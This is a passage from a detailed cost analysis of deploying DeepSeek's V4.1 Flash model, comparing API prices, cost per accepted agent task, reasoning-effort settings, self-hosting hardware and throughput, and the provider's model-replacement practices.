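The September cut lowered the price of cached input by 57% in dollars (60% in yuan, according to Liu Xiaojie) and the price of output by only 9%. Off-peak, V4.1 Flash input costs about 7% more than V4 Flash input did in July, and output costs more than twice as much. At peak, output costs over four times as much. A company that budgeted for V4 Flash in July and moves to V4.1 Flash should therefore expect a higher bill for the same number of tokens.

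DeepSeek reserves the right to change its prices and recommends that customers top up their prepaid balance according to actual use. This is sound advice, because prices changed twice in about six weeks. A buyer could also check whether the project would still be worthwhile at double the current rates.

### What one agent run costs

Suppose the billing agent needs 40 calls to the model to find and repair a fault. Over the run, the agent sends 4 million cached tokens and 120,000 new ones, and the model writes 60,000. These numbers fit an agent whose instructions and tool descriptions take up about 12,000 tokens, already cached from earlier runs, and whose conversation grows by 4,500 tokens with each call.

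| Part of the bill | Tokens | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 4,000,000 | $0.012 | $0.024 | $1.60 |
| New input | 120,000 | $0.018 | $0.036 | $0.48 |
| Output | 60,000 | $0.036 | $0.072 | $1.20 |
| Total | 4,180,000 | $0.066 | $0.132 | $3.28 |

The run costs about 7 cents off-peak and 13 cents at peak on V4.1 Flash. It would cost about $3.28 at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's much larger model. Cached input makes up nearly 96% of the tokens but only 18% of the V4.1 Flash bill. More than half of that bill is for output, which makes up 1.4% of the tokens.

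If the cache never worked, the server would charge the full input rate for all 4.12 million input tokens, and the off-peak run would cost $0.65, ten times as much. A harness can cause this by changing something near the start of the prompt in every call, such as the current time or the list of tools. The model would give equally good answers, so the company might notice the fault only on the bill.

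Running at off-peak times saves 6.6 cents per run, or $66 per thousand runs. That makes it worthwhile for overnight jobs, but not when a developer has to wait for the result, because a developer's time at $60 an hour costs $1 a minute.

### The same run on other models

The next table shows what the same token counts would cost with other models. It uses the prices Franzen collected in September, plus Yotta Labs' figures for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model available since 22 September. A dash marks models for which Franzen listed no cached rate, so their totals cover only new input and output. All totals exclude separate fees for writing to a cache.

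| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 Flash | $0.10 | – | $0.30 | $0.03 plus cached input |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | – | $1.20 | $0.10 plus cached input |
| MiniMax-M3 | $0.30 | – | $1.20 | $0.11 plus cached input |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.13 |
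| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | – | $3.75 | $0.32 plus cached input |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | – | $4.40 | $0.43 plus cached input |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $2.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $4.10 |

V4.1 Flash costs much less than the other models in DeepSeek's own benchmark table, but GPT-6 Luna is a close competitor on price. Luna's prices for new input and output are lower at all hours, and V4.1 Flash is cheaper only for cached input. In this run, V4.1 Flash is cheaper off-peak and Luna is cheaper at peak. With the same new input and output, V4.1 Flash would need at least 1.7 million cached tokens to be cheaper off-peak. A chatbot that answers short, unrelated questions would therefore cost less on Luna, if both models' answers were the same length.

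MiMo-V2.5 Flash would cost less than V4.1 Flash off-peak if Xiaomi charged less than about $0.009 for cached input. A buyer should look up that rate before accepting or rejecting the model. Google's price for Gemini 3.8 Flash applies only until 31 December 2026, so it is a poor basis for a 2027 budget.

Franzen ranked the models by the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens. This ranking suits a job that reads as many tokens as it writes. The billing agent reads almost 70 tokens for each one it writes, mostly from the cache, so the ranking is of little use for an agent.

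### Cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests

Some models generate far more tokens than others to do the same job, so comparing their costs using equal token counts is unrealistic. Artificial Analysis calculates each model's cost per task from its own tests. For each test, it adds up the charges for new input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning and answers, then divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages the results across tests, using their weights in the Intelligence Index.

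The October version of V4.1 Flash cost $0.26 per task at maximum effort on version 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis lists the model at its peak rates. If it also used those rates to calculate the cost per task, the same work would cost about $0.13 off-peak.

At $0.26, V4.1 Flash ranks 21st on cost among the 43 large open-weight models that the firm compares. Its listed token prices are about 30% below the median of comparable models, but it used 50% more output tokens than the median, which cancels out the lower price (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).

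At peak hours, V4.1 Flash has the same price per output token as GPT-5.6 Luna, but it generates about 36% more output, so its output would cost about 36% more. Off-peak, its output would cost about 32% less than Luna's.

Wallstreetcn's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* reported Artificial Analysis's earlier costs per task, which were about $0.03 for V4 Flash, $0.86 for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Buyers can compare these four figures with one another, but not with the $0.26 for V4.1 Flash, because Artificial Analysis later replaced several tests with longer agent tasks.

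Price increases explain only part of the ninefold difference in cost per task. V4.1 Flash's peak rates are 2.1 times V4 Flash's July rates for input and 4.3 times for output. Even if output had been the only expense, higher prices would have raised the cost per task from $0.03 to about $0.13. The rest of the $0.26 must come from V4.1 Flash using more tokens per task.

Artificial Analysis spent $72.02 running V4 Flash on the older index, and most of that, about $59, was for output tokens (210 million at $0.28 per million). At V4.1 Flash's peak rate, the same number of output tokens would cost $252.

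The July results also show that list prices can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. GPT-5.6 Luna's output price was more than four times V4 Flash's, but its cost per task was only about two thirds higher, at $0.05, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

Artificial Analysis's cost per task is the cost of an attempt, because it includes the tokens from failed attempts but is not divided by the success rate. It probably also excludes the time a customer's staff would spend checking the work.

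### From an attempt to an accepted task

Aleinikov (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Explained*, advised engineers to compare the cost per accepted result, including retries and tool costs. Tool costs are charges for services the agent uses during a run, such as paid searches or test servers.

Suppose that someone checks every attempt, that the agent tries again after each rejection, and that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. With a success rate of *p*, the agent will need 1/*p* attempts on average. The cost per accepted task is then

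(run cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate.

This illustrative calculation compares V4.1 Flash at $0.066 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol at $3.28. It assumes a success rate of 65.5% for V4.1 Flash, the launch version's result on DeepSWE under OpenCode, and 73% for Sol, the score DeepSeek listed for it. At those rates, V4.1 Flash needs an average of 1.53 attempts per accepted task and Sol needs 1.37.

| Checking cost per attempt | V4.1 Flash, per accepted task | GPT-5.6 Sol, per accepted task |
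|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.10 | $4.49 |
| $5 | $7.73 | $11.34 |
| $28 | $42.85 | $42.85 |
| $50 | $76.44 | $72.99 |
| $100 | $152.77 | $141.48 |

If checking costs $60 an hour, a five-minute check costs $5, and V4.1 Flash is clearly cheaper. If a check takes 50 minutes, Sol is cheaper because the company has fewer bad attempts to check, even though each Sol run costs 50 times as much. The two models break even when a check takes about 28 minutes.

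For a cheaper model with run cost *r*₁ and success rate *p*₁, and a more expensive and more successful one with *r*₂ and *p*₂, the break-even checking cost is

(*p*₁*r*₂ − *p*₂*r*₁) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

DeepSeek's token price has little effect on this result. The break-even point falls from $28.00 to $27.36 at peak rates, and to about $22 with no caching. The success rates matter far more. The break-even point would rise to $70 with the 69.8% that V4.1 Flash scored under Claude Code, and fall to about $15 with 60%. If V4.1 Flash had a higher success rate than the other model, it would be cheaper whatever the checking cost. According to Yotta Labs, DeepSeek reports 77.0% on DeepSWE for the October version, which would be enough if the model did as well in the company's own harness.

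The comparison is somewhat unfair to V4.1 Flash, because it uses one of the model's lowest results and a score for Sol from an unknown harness. A company should replace both numbers with results from its own trial. The break-even point will still be uncertain, because the two success rates differ by 7.5 points and the margin of error for a single model on 100 tasks is about nine points. A 100-task trial could support a choice between the models if checks take five minutes, but not if they take half an hour.

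### When retrying does not help

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If V4.1 Flash always solved the same 65.5% of tasks and never the rest, every retry would waste a run and a check.

A company could instead allow one attempt and give failed jobs to a developer. The average cost per task is then

run cost + checking cost + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing the job by hand.

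Each model gets one check per task, so the checking cost no longer affects the comparison. Sol's run costs $3.21 more but leaves developers 7.5 fewer tasks in every hundred. Sol is therefore cheaper if a failed task costs more than about $43 ($3.21 ÷ 0.075) to do by hand, which is 43 minutes of work at $60 an hour.

Which model is cheaper depends on how the company handles failures. If a check takes five minutes and a repair by hand takes two hours, V4.1 Flash is cheaper when retries work ($7.73 against $11.34) but more expensive when every failure goes to a developer ($46.47 against $40.68). A trial that runs each task three times would show which case is closer to the truth. If the model usually fails the same tasks every time, the company should stop after one or two attempts and pass the task to a stronger model or a person.

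Checkers also make mistakes, and they let through more faulty results when a model fails more often. If they wrongly approve 5% of bad results, about 26 of every 1,000 results accepted from V4.1 Flash would be faulty, compared with 18 from Sol. Eight more faults per thousand hardly matter for internal drafts, but in billing software one wrong repair could cost more than all the tokens in the project.

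### How much reasoning effort to buy

Companies can also change the cost of a run by adjusting reasoning effort. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, settings of 60 to 80 keep most of the accuracy while using less than half the tokens, and the last step up to 100 makes agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for small gains. DeepSeek therefore recommends moderate settings for everyday agent work and the maximum for the hardest tasks. Its API default of 75 is in the moderate range.

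This is good advice for work that nobody checks by hand. A company that sorts a million emails, with 1,000 new input tokens and 500 output tokens each, would pay $150 for input and $300 for output at off-peak prices. Halving the output would save $150, a third of the bill, and a small loss of accuracy might not matter.

When people check the results, using fewer tokens can raise the cost of each accepted task. DeepSWE success rises from 66.0% at an effort of 25 to 74.2% at 100. If the whole run costs 2.5 times as much at the higher setting ($0.066 instead of $0.026), that setting is still cheaper per accepted task when a check costs more than 29 cents, because it produces fewer failures to check.

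The same reasoning applies to the last step, from 75 to 100, although the gain is smaller. If that step made a run 1.7 times as expensive and raised the success rate by one point, from 73.2% to 74.2%, it would still pay for itself once a check cost about $2. But the longer run takes more time. At 200 tokens per second, 60,000 output tokens take five minutes to write and 35,000 take about three. A developer waiting for the agent would lose two minutes, worth about $2 at $60 an hour, so the step would mostly benefit runs that nobody is waiting for.

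These figures hold only if extra effort improves results, which it did not always do in DeepSeek's harness tests. A company can check this by running 20 or 30 of its trial tasks at two effort settings, though so few tasks would clearly show only a large difference.

### Integration, testing and monitoring

Some costs do not depend on the number of tasks. An engineer has to connect the model, adapt tool definitions and work through the compatibility tests. Someone then has to prepare the trial, and staff need instructions on when to use the model and how to check its output. After that, the company has to monitor costs and failures. If it runs the model on its own servers, it pays for hardware and maintenance staff instead of paying DeepSeek by the token.

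Dividing these fixed costs by the number of accepted tasks gives the amount to add to each one. In another invented example, integration takes 80 hours at $60 an hour, or $4,800. The trial gives V4.1 Flash and Sol the same 100 tasks, three times each:

| Setup cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 80 hours × $60 | $4,800 |
| Tokens for V4.1 Flash | 300 runs × $0.066 | $20 |
| Tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol | 300 runs × $3.28 | $984 |
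| Checking | 600 attempts × $5 | $3,000 |
| Total | | $8,804 |

If each check costs $5 and retries succeed, V4.1 Flash saves $3.61 per accepted task compared with Sol. At that rate, a company would recover the setup cost after about 2,400 accepted tasks. That would take less than three weeks with 200 suitable tasks a day, but a year with 200 a month, and DeepSeek may well have replaced the model by then.

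The saving would be far smaller for a company that already uses another cheap model. In the example run, V4.1 Flash is less than 2 cents cheaper off-peak than GPT-6 Luna. No realistic number of tasks would recover $8,804 at that rate, so the company would need a better reason to switch, such as a higher success rate. If each check costs $5, raising the success rate from 65% to 70% saves about 55 cents per accepted task, which is more than the cost of running either model.

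Testing is also a recurring expense. DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-flash after little more than five weeks. Repeating the 300 runs for V4.1 Flash alone would cost about $1,520, nearly all of it for checking, which equals the savings from about 420 accepted tasks. A smaller, reusable test with automatic checks would cost much less and could still catch serious problems.

In some organisations, changing models requires a safety review as well as a technical test, and a company could easily leave the cost of that review out of its budget. The evidence here is one anonymous comment on the Hacker News thread *DeepSeek launching v4.1 flash cheaper and more capable than v4 pro* (nickweb, 2026), which linked to DeepSeek's price notice. The commenter, who said they worked for an education department, wrote that the department carefully reviews the safety of each new model for its student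 chatbot. They had expected this to be needless bureaucracy, but found that about every other upgrade measurably changed how well the model followed instructions to avoid sensitive topics.

Few companies seem ready to do these calculations. In the VentureBeat survey that Franzen cited, 12% of companies had not yet dealt with memory limits such as KV cache capacity, and another 7% did not know about them. The share that can work out a cost per accepted task is probably below the 47% that rigorously track AI costs, because a company can track its computing bill closely without recording how long its staff spend checking results.

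For each attempt, the company needs a simple record of the number of cached, new and output tokens, the start time, the effort setting, any tool charges, the minutes someone spent checking the result, and whether that person accepted it. It should keep failed attempts under the same task number as the one that succeeded. Otherwise three attempts at one invoice fault will look like three jobs, and the calculated cost per accepted task will be too low.

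## Measurements from running the model on one's own hardware

A company that runs V4.1 Flash itself pays for machines by the hour rather than by the token. Its costs therefore depend on how much hardware the model needs and how fast that hardware generates tokens. vLLM has published set-ups and measurements for a range of machines, all using the launch version. The October version has the same size and configuration, so it should run at a similar speed, but vLLM has not repeated the tests.

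### What has to fit in memory

The model's files take up about 511 GB, or 476 GiB (hardware documents use both units, and a GiB is about 7% larger). DeepSeek stores most of the weights in four bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all 552 billion parameters would take up only about 276 GB.

| Part of the model | Size in GiB |
|---|---|
| Experts, including those of the draft model | 259.5 |
| Engram lookup tables | 183.1 |
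| Scaling factors for the compressed numbers | 21.9 |
| Attention and other shared layers | 6.9 |
| Vocabulary layers | 3.9 |

Most of the difference comes from the lookup tables, which are not included in the 552 billion figure and use a full byte per number. The draft model adds another 14 billion parameters.

vLLM recommends at least 614 GB of GPU memory, which is the size of the files plus 20% for everything else the server has to hold. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB. A smaller one will do if the lookup tables move to the server's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper. According to vLLM, this does not change the model's output. The server then needs about 190 GiB of ordinary memory for the tables alone.

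General-purpose memory calculators can mislead buyers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash GPU Requirements*, a page from the GPU rental company Spheron, lists a requirement of roughly 1,664 GB in a 16-bit format. Nobody needs to run the model that way, because DeepSeek's own files are already mostly four-bit.

### Set-ups that work

| Hardware | Memory per GPU | Moved to ordinary memory | Room for cached tokens |
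|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | Lookup tables | About 20 million |
| 4 × AMD MI325X | 256 GB | Lookup tables | About 11 million |
| 2 × AMD MI355X | 288 GiB | Lookup tables | – |
| 1 × NVIDIA GB300, in a DGX Station | 252 GB | Lookup tables and 60 GiB of experts | About 3 million |

Each of the four H200s holds 81.2 GiB of weights and has 38.5 GiB left for the KV cache. The cache has room for twenty million tokens, enough for 19 maximum-length conversations or 200 of 100,000 tokens each. Because the cache is compact, the weights and the number of simultaneous requests should limit a server before the cache does, according to vLLM.

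Newer NVIDIA GPUs have more memory, so two are enough. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* gives the full start-up commands for its hardware tests, including runs on two B200s and two B300s. Companies can copy these commands, but Artificial Analysis explains in a comment that it turned off adaptive verification, which lets a busy server check fewer of the draft model's doubtful guesses, because the feature crashed vLLM under heavy load on B300 and GB300 GPUs. Companies that host the model themselves may therefore have to do without the feature under heavy load, when it would help most.

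AMD's hardware has more restrictions. vLLM does not run adaptive verification on it. The MI355X and MI325X commands need a pre-release build of vLLM, and AMD builds from before 13 October crash the first time a request reuses cached text, which would happen almost immediately with an agent. The older MI300X, with 192 GB per GPU, works in groups of four but not in pairs. With two GPUs, the weights left 13.5 GiB too little memory for the cache, and the server did not start. A company that already owns AMD GPUs can use them for V4.1 Flash, but its engineers will probably spend more time on setup and updates.

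Since version 0.31.0, vLLM can also move the model's cache to ordinary memory or disk, much as DeepSeek does on its own service. In a small test on four H200s, vLLM reloaded caches three times from memory and three times from disk after a restart, and the answers matched the originals each time. The test shows that the feature works but was too small to measure how much money it saves with hundreds of users.

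### One workstation and up to sixteen users

The DGX Station is an NVIDIA workstation with a single GB300 GPU and 496 GB of system memory. vLLM reports the total speed of prose generation on this machine for different numbers of simultaneous requests. Dividing the total speed by the number of requests gives the speed each user would see.

| Simultaneous requests | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each |
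|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 124 | 62 |
| 4 | 168 | 42 |
| 8 | 302 | 38 |
| 12 | 378 | 32 |
| 16 | 416–423 | 26 |

With sixteen simultaneous users, the machine generates more than four times as much text in total as with one, but each user waits longer. Total output rises because the GPU can work on many requests each time it reads the weights from memory. If the billing agent writes 60,000 tokens to repair a fault, this takes 11 minutes when the agent is the only user and 38 minutes when it is one of sixteen. At the speeds that Artificial Analysis measured on hosted services, it would take four to six minutes.

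A coding agent could run somewhat faster than these figures, because the draft model predicts code more accurately than open-ended text. But the figures don't include the time needed to read long prompts.

On the first start, the software takes 75 to 90 minutes to tune itself to the hardware, and it must do so again after a change of settings or software version. Later starts take about seven minutes if the company has saved the tuning results. The model also occupies about 430 of the 494 GiB of usable ordinary memory, which leaves the workstation little room for other jobs.

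### SemiAnalysis's results on larger systems

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, runs a benchmark called AgentX that replays recorded coding sessions. SemiAnalysis began with 393 of its own Claude Code sessions, which it anonymised while keeping the pattern of repeated text. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists what a very large cloud company would pay per million tokens if each user received 50 tokens per second:

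| GPU | V4.1 Flash | V4 Pro, August version |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 | $0.004 | $0.011 |
| AMD MI355X | $0.006 | $0.018 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | $0.006 | $0.011 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | $0.015 | – |

V4.1 Flash costs between a third and a little over half as much to run as V4 Pro on the same type of GPU. This is outside evidence that its low price reflects low serving costs and not just a subsidy. It is weaker evidence that the new design lowers costs, because V4 Pro is a much larger model and would cost more to run anyway. The GB200 result is hard to compare with the others because it came from a different serving program, SGLang.

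The $0.004 figure isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's output price of $0.60, because SemiAnalysis counts every token, including cached input, which makes up nearly all of the total. In SemiAnalysis' tests of the V4 models, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

vLLM also states that its MI355X throughput runs used simulated acceptance, which means the server kept a preset average of 3.51 tokens per round, whether or not the full model would have accepted the draft model's guesses. Testers do this so that differences in the text don't affect a comparison of hardware. vLLM has no such note for the NVIDIA runs. If a company's own text yielded only 2.8 tokens per round, its MI355X servers would generate text about 20% more slowly than in the benchmark.

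Artificial Analysis's hardware benchmark avoids this problem because its published commands for V4.1 Flash use real checking wherever the draft model is on. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test based on private coding sessions with an average input of about 27,000 tokens. The benchmark reports throughput per GPU, per megawatt and per dollar of rental, so it is useful for comparing hardware before renting any. It too counts cached input in the total. A company can't copy every system listed, though, because several of NVIDIA's entries for its new Vera Rubin machines relied on software patches that Artificial Analysis says are not public.

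### Turning speed into cost

The cost of writing a million tokens on one's own hardware is

hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time busy) × 1,000,000.

At 416 tokens per second, the DGX Station generates about 1.5 million tokens an hour. DeepSeek charges $0.90 off-peak or $1.80 at peak for that much output through its API. To compete on output alone, the workstation's purchase price, electricity and upkeep would have to total less than that per hour.

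Running the model on this machine can replace very little API spending. Sixteen simultaneous requests, kept running day and night for a year, would replace at most about $7,900 of output at off-peak prices. Over 2,000 working hours, they would replace $1,800. Electricity could offset about a quarter of these savings, since a machine that draws 1.5 kilowatts costs about 23 cents an hour to power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

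Including input in the cost comparison favors the workstation slightly. The billing agent generates 60,000 tokens per run, so 1.5 million output tokens correspond to 25 runs, for which DeepSeek charges $1.65 off-peak, including input. But the workstation would also have to process the new input for those runs, so it would generate fewer than 1.5 million tokens in the hour.

### A rented server at 20% and 80% use

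Spheron rents out a server with eight B300 GPUs for about $46.72 an hour, or $5.84 per GPU. Two measurements give a rough range for how much work such a server could do.

The lower figure comes from Lambda, another company that rents out GPUs. It tested the older V4 Flash on eight B200s, running 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The server generated 1,222 tokens per second. This probably understates what eight B300s can do with V4.1 Flash, because 32 simultaneous requests is a light load for a server of that size.

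The higher estimate follows from SemiAnalysis's costs. *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a very large cloud company. For V4.1 Flash to cost $0.004 per million tokens, each GPU must process about 157,000 tokens per second. If one token in 214 is output, as in the median AgentX request, eight GPUs would generate about 5,900 output tokens per second. This is rough because it mixes medians from the V4 models with a cost for V4.1 Flash, and the rounding of $0.004 could by itself shift the result by about 12%.

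The next table gives the combined cost of a million output tokens and the input that goes with them. The costs for agent sessions are based on an assumed 95% of the input being cached, in line with the hit rate of more than 95% in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*. The last row uses the standard prices of DeepInfra, which hosts the model and charges $0.06 per million cached tokens, 20 times DeepSeek's off-peak rate.

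| Option | Short requests, nothing cached | Long agent sessions, mostly cached |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server, busy 20% of the time | $53.10 | $11.06 |
| Rented server, busy 80% of the time | $13.28 | $2.77 |
| DeepSeek's API, off-peak | $1.80 | $2.81 |
| DeepSeek's API, peak | $3.60 | $5.61 |
| Another host's API | $3.60 | $16.54 |

By Lambda's figures, renting a server for short requests costs much more than using any of the APIs. Even a server with four times Lambda's throughput, busy 80% of the time, would cost $3.32, well above DeepSeek's off-peak price.

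The result for agents depends on which API the company would otherwise use. A rented server has to be busy about 79% of the time to match DeepSeek's off-peak price and 39% to match its peak price. To match the other host's price, it has to be busy only 13% of the time, because agents send a lot of cached input and that host charges much more for it than DeepSeek does. A company that can use DeepSeek's own service will therefore rarely save money by renting GPUs, but one that has ruled it out might, if its agents keep the server busy enough.

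High use is hard to reach when all the developers work in one time zone. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week, so the server would be idle about three quarters of the time even if they used it fully while at work. The company could return the server each evening if the rental contract allows it, but it would have to reload 511 GB of files every morning. Running overnight jobs, such as sorting documents or running tests, is a better option.

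The busy-server case in the agent column also assumes very heavy use. At 50 tokens per second for each user, 5,900 tokens per second means almost 120 agents generating text at once. An average load of 80% would take about 95 agents generating at once, day and night.

A quicker check, which requires no throughput figures, is to compare the server's rent with the API bill for the same work. The eight-GPU server costs about $34,100 a month, so renting it can't save money if the company's API bill would be lower. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, the billing agent costs 6.6 cents per run and would have to make more than 500,000 runs a month to cost that much. For two GPUs at the same rate per GPU, the threshold is about $8,500 a month, or 129,000 runs.

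### Why a large provider pays less

A provider with many customers can keep its GPUs busy for more of the day because some companies' developers start work when others go home. DeepSeek's off-peak discount also encourages customers to move flexible jobs to times when its servers would otherwise be less busy.

A company that owns its GPUs also pays less for each one. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a B300 at $2.26 an hour, about 39% of Spheron's rental price. The rental price covers the seller's profit and idle machines as well as the hardware.

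Large systems can also divide the work more efficiently. Reading a prompt takes a lot of computation, while the speed of writing an answer depends mostly on how quickly the GPU can fetch weights from memory. A provider can assign separate GPUs to each stage and adjust the split to suit the traffic. In one AgentX configuration that vLLM describes, 32 GB300s read prompts and another 32 wrote answers for 10,888 simulated clients, or 170 per GPU, although many of those clients would have been waiting for a tool or for their turn at any moment. A company with two GPUs has to do both jobs on the same hardware.

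The newest large systems also save power. NVIDIA says its GB300 racks, each with 72 linked GPUs, serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200s when running V4 Pro. That is a vendor's best case for a different model, so the advantage for V4.1 Flash could be much smaller.

Faster responses also cost more. In SemiAnalysis's tests of V4 Pro on GB300 racks, the cost per million tokens rose from $0.006 to $0.016 as the target speed per user increased and the number of simultaneous requests fell from about 1,100 to 380. A provider can serve customers who want fast answers on one group of machines and run less urgent work on another, but a company with one server has to compromise between speed and cost.

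In its invitation to discuss deployments of 2,000 GPUs, DeepSeek also mentions a storage cluster, which could hold a disk cache. At that scale, a company could copy much of DeepSeek's set-up. Renting 2,000 B300s at Spheron's price would cost about $11,700 an hour, or more than $100 million a year, so the invitation is aimed at cloud companies and very large users.

### Staff, spare capacity and power

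The formula's hourly cost should include staff time as well as rental. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spends 80 hours a month installing updates, watching for faults and answering developers' questions, that adds $4,800 a month. This raises the cost of the eight-GPU server by 14% and that of a two-GPU server by 56%, because a small server takes about as much staff time as a large one.

Spare capacity can cost even more, because a company that uses the model for work that cannot stop needs a second server in case the first fails. With a full spare and the engineer's time, the total cost is more than twice the rental of one server. The break-even point against the other host's API rises from 13% use of the main server to about 29%. Against DeepSeek's off-peak price it rises to 169%, which is more than the server can handle. A company could avoid the spare by sending requests to a hosted API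 during a breakdown, if its data rules allow that.

Rental prices normally include electricity and cooling. A company that buys its hardware has to add both to its hourly cost, along with the purchase price divided by the number of hours it expects to use the machine before replacing it. It should estimate those hours conservatively, because DeepSeek's next Flash model might need more memory, as V4.1 Flash did, and the company would then have to buy more GPUs or keep running an older model.

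### When self-hosting is still worth it

Some companies, such as hospitals or defence suppliers, may have rules against sending certain data to an outside service. They cannot use DeepSeek's service for that data, so they should compare V4.1 Flash with other models they could run on the same machines. The extra cost of self-hosting is then part of the cost of keeping the data in-house. For a small team with such rules, a DGX Station could be a sensible choice despite its slow text generation. If the rules cover only certain suppliers or countries, a rented server or a private endpoint from a host such as DeepInfra may be enough.

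Another good reason to run the model on one's own hardware is that the version stays fixed. A company that has to show an auditor exactly how it produced a result may need the same weights a year later, when DeepSeek may have replaced them on its API. The company can keep a copy of the model files and serving software, use an API for daily work, and rent hardware for a few hours when it needs to reproduce a result. This works only if the API served the same weights when it produced the original result.

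Steady, heavy use can justify self-hosting on cost alone, mainly for a company whose agents send long, repetitive prompts and whose API host charges a high price for cached input. The estimate of 5,900 tokens per second is too uncertain to base a purchase on, so the company should measure its own throughput. It can rent Spheron's eight-GPU server for about $1,120 a day, replay a day of recorded agent requests with their original pauses, and count the output tokens and the hours the server was busy. The test should use real acceptance of draft tokens and check that the slowest users still get answers fast enough. The company can then divide the full hourly cost by the measured hourly output to get a cost per output token, and compare that with its API bill for the same requests.

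## How the hosted service has changed, and how hosts differ

On 10 September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and began sending requests for it to V4.1 Flash. Customers did not have to change their software, because the old model name, deepseek-v4-flash, kept working. DeepSeek did the same with its experimental vision model 20 days after releasing it.

DeepSeek describes this arrangement as temporary but has given no end date. In April it gave customers three months to stop using two older names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner. Software that still uses the name deepseek-v4-flash could stop working after similar notice, so a company should change the name to deepseek-flash now. Yotta Labs points out that this change also makes the name in the company's logs match the model used.

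A program that has requested deepseek-v4-flash since April has probably received answers from four sets of weights: the April preview, the July version, V4.1 Flash and the October version. The last three arrived within 11 weeks.

### The V4 Pro plan that DeepSeek dropped

DeepSeek also planned to move V4 Pro customers to V4.1 Flash but changed its mind before the deadline. On 9 September it announced that all requests for V4 Pro would go to V4.1 Flash, at the lower price, until V4.1 Pro came out. The next day it postponed the switch to noon Beijing time on 14 September, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). 于 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek宣布V4 Pro四天后下线，一个更便宜的模型将接班* that customers who kept using the service after the change would be accepting the new billing, and those who objected could leave and ask for a refund.

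By the evening of 11 September, DeepSeek had decided to keep V4 Pro running with unchanged billing, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026). DeepSeek attributed the decision to "user demand" and promised notice of any further change. V4 Pro was still running as a separate service on 25 November, when IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded a three-minute fault in it. Pages from launch day may be out of date on this point, since DeepSeek's announcement and The Next Web's report both describe the switch as settled.

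Developers objected on Hacker News that a workflow validated on one model should not move to another at a few days' notice. DeepSeek argued that the new model was better, faster and cheaper. In an email to customers, which lionkor (2026) posted to the forum as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, the company cited "extensive internal and external testing" and invited customers to report any problems they found when comparing the two models. Its view had some outside support. Artificial Analysis scored V4.1 Flash above V4 Pro at launch, and Yotta Labs thought it was probably an upgrade for agents and coding, though not necessarily for knowledge work without tools.

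Both sides could be right, because a model can be better on average and still fail at jobs its predecessor handled. Suppose V4 Pro passes 63 of 100 tasks and V4.1 Flash passes 74, roughly their scores on DeepSWE. V4.1 Flash might pass all 63 of the tasks V4 Pro passed and 11 more, or it might fail nine of those 63 and pass 20 others. In the second case, a company whose daily work includes those nine tasks would be worse off, which the average score would not show.

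The lower price would not necessarily have made up for this. A run of the billing agent costs about 29 cents at V4 Pro's off-peak rates and 7 cents on V4.1 Flash. But if a person spends $5 worth of time checking each result, that saving disappears once the success rate falls from 70% to below about 67%. The price matters much more for work that nobody checks by hand.

DeepSeek gave V4 Flash customers no such reprieve, but the model's weights are public, so other companies can still offer it. Yotta Labs does, at a flat rate of $0.33 per million input tokens and $0.99 per million output tokens, with no discount for cached input. A run of the billing agent would cost $1.42 there, about 21 times as much as on V4.1 Flash at DeepSeek. Sorting emails would cost less than twice as much as on V4.1 Flash, because little of the input repeats.

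### New weights under the same name in October

On 17 October, DeepSeek replaced the weights behind deepseek-flash with the October version. It announced the change the same day and told customers to keep using deepseek-flash to get the latest model. It mentioned no separate name for the launch version, so customers who wanted to stay on the September weights had to get them elsewhere. DeepSeek's website and app changed too, so staff who tried out prompts there also got the new model.

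DeepSeek's change log records 11 changes of the model behind deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026, two of them only a week apart. One exception to this practice came in December 2025, when DeepSeek offered a special version of its V3.2 model at a temporary address that included the expiry date. A similar address for the September weights would have given customers a few weeks to compare the two versions on the same service.

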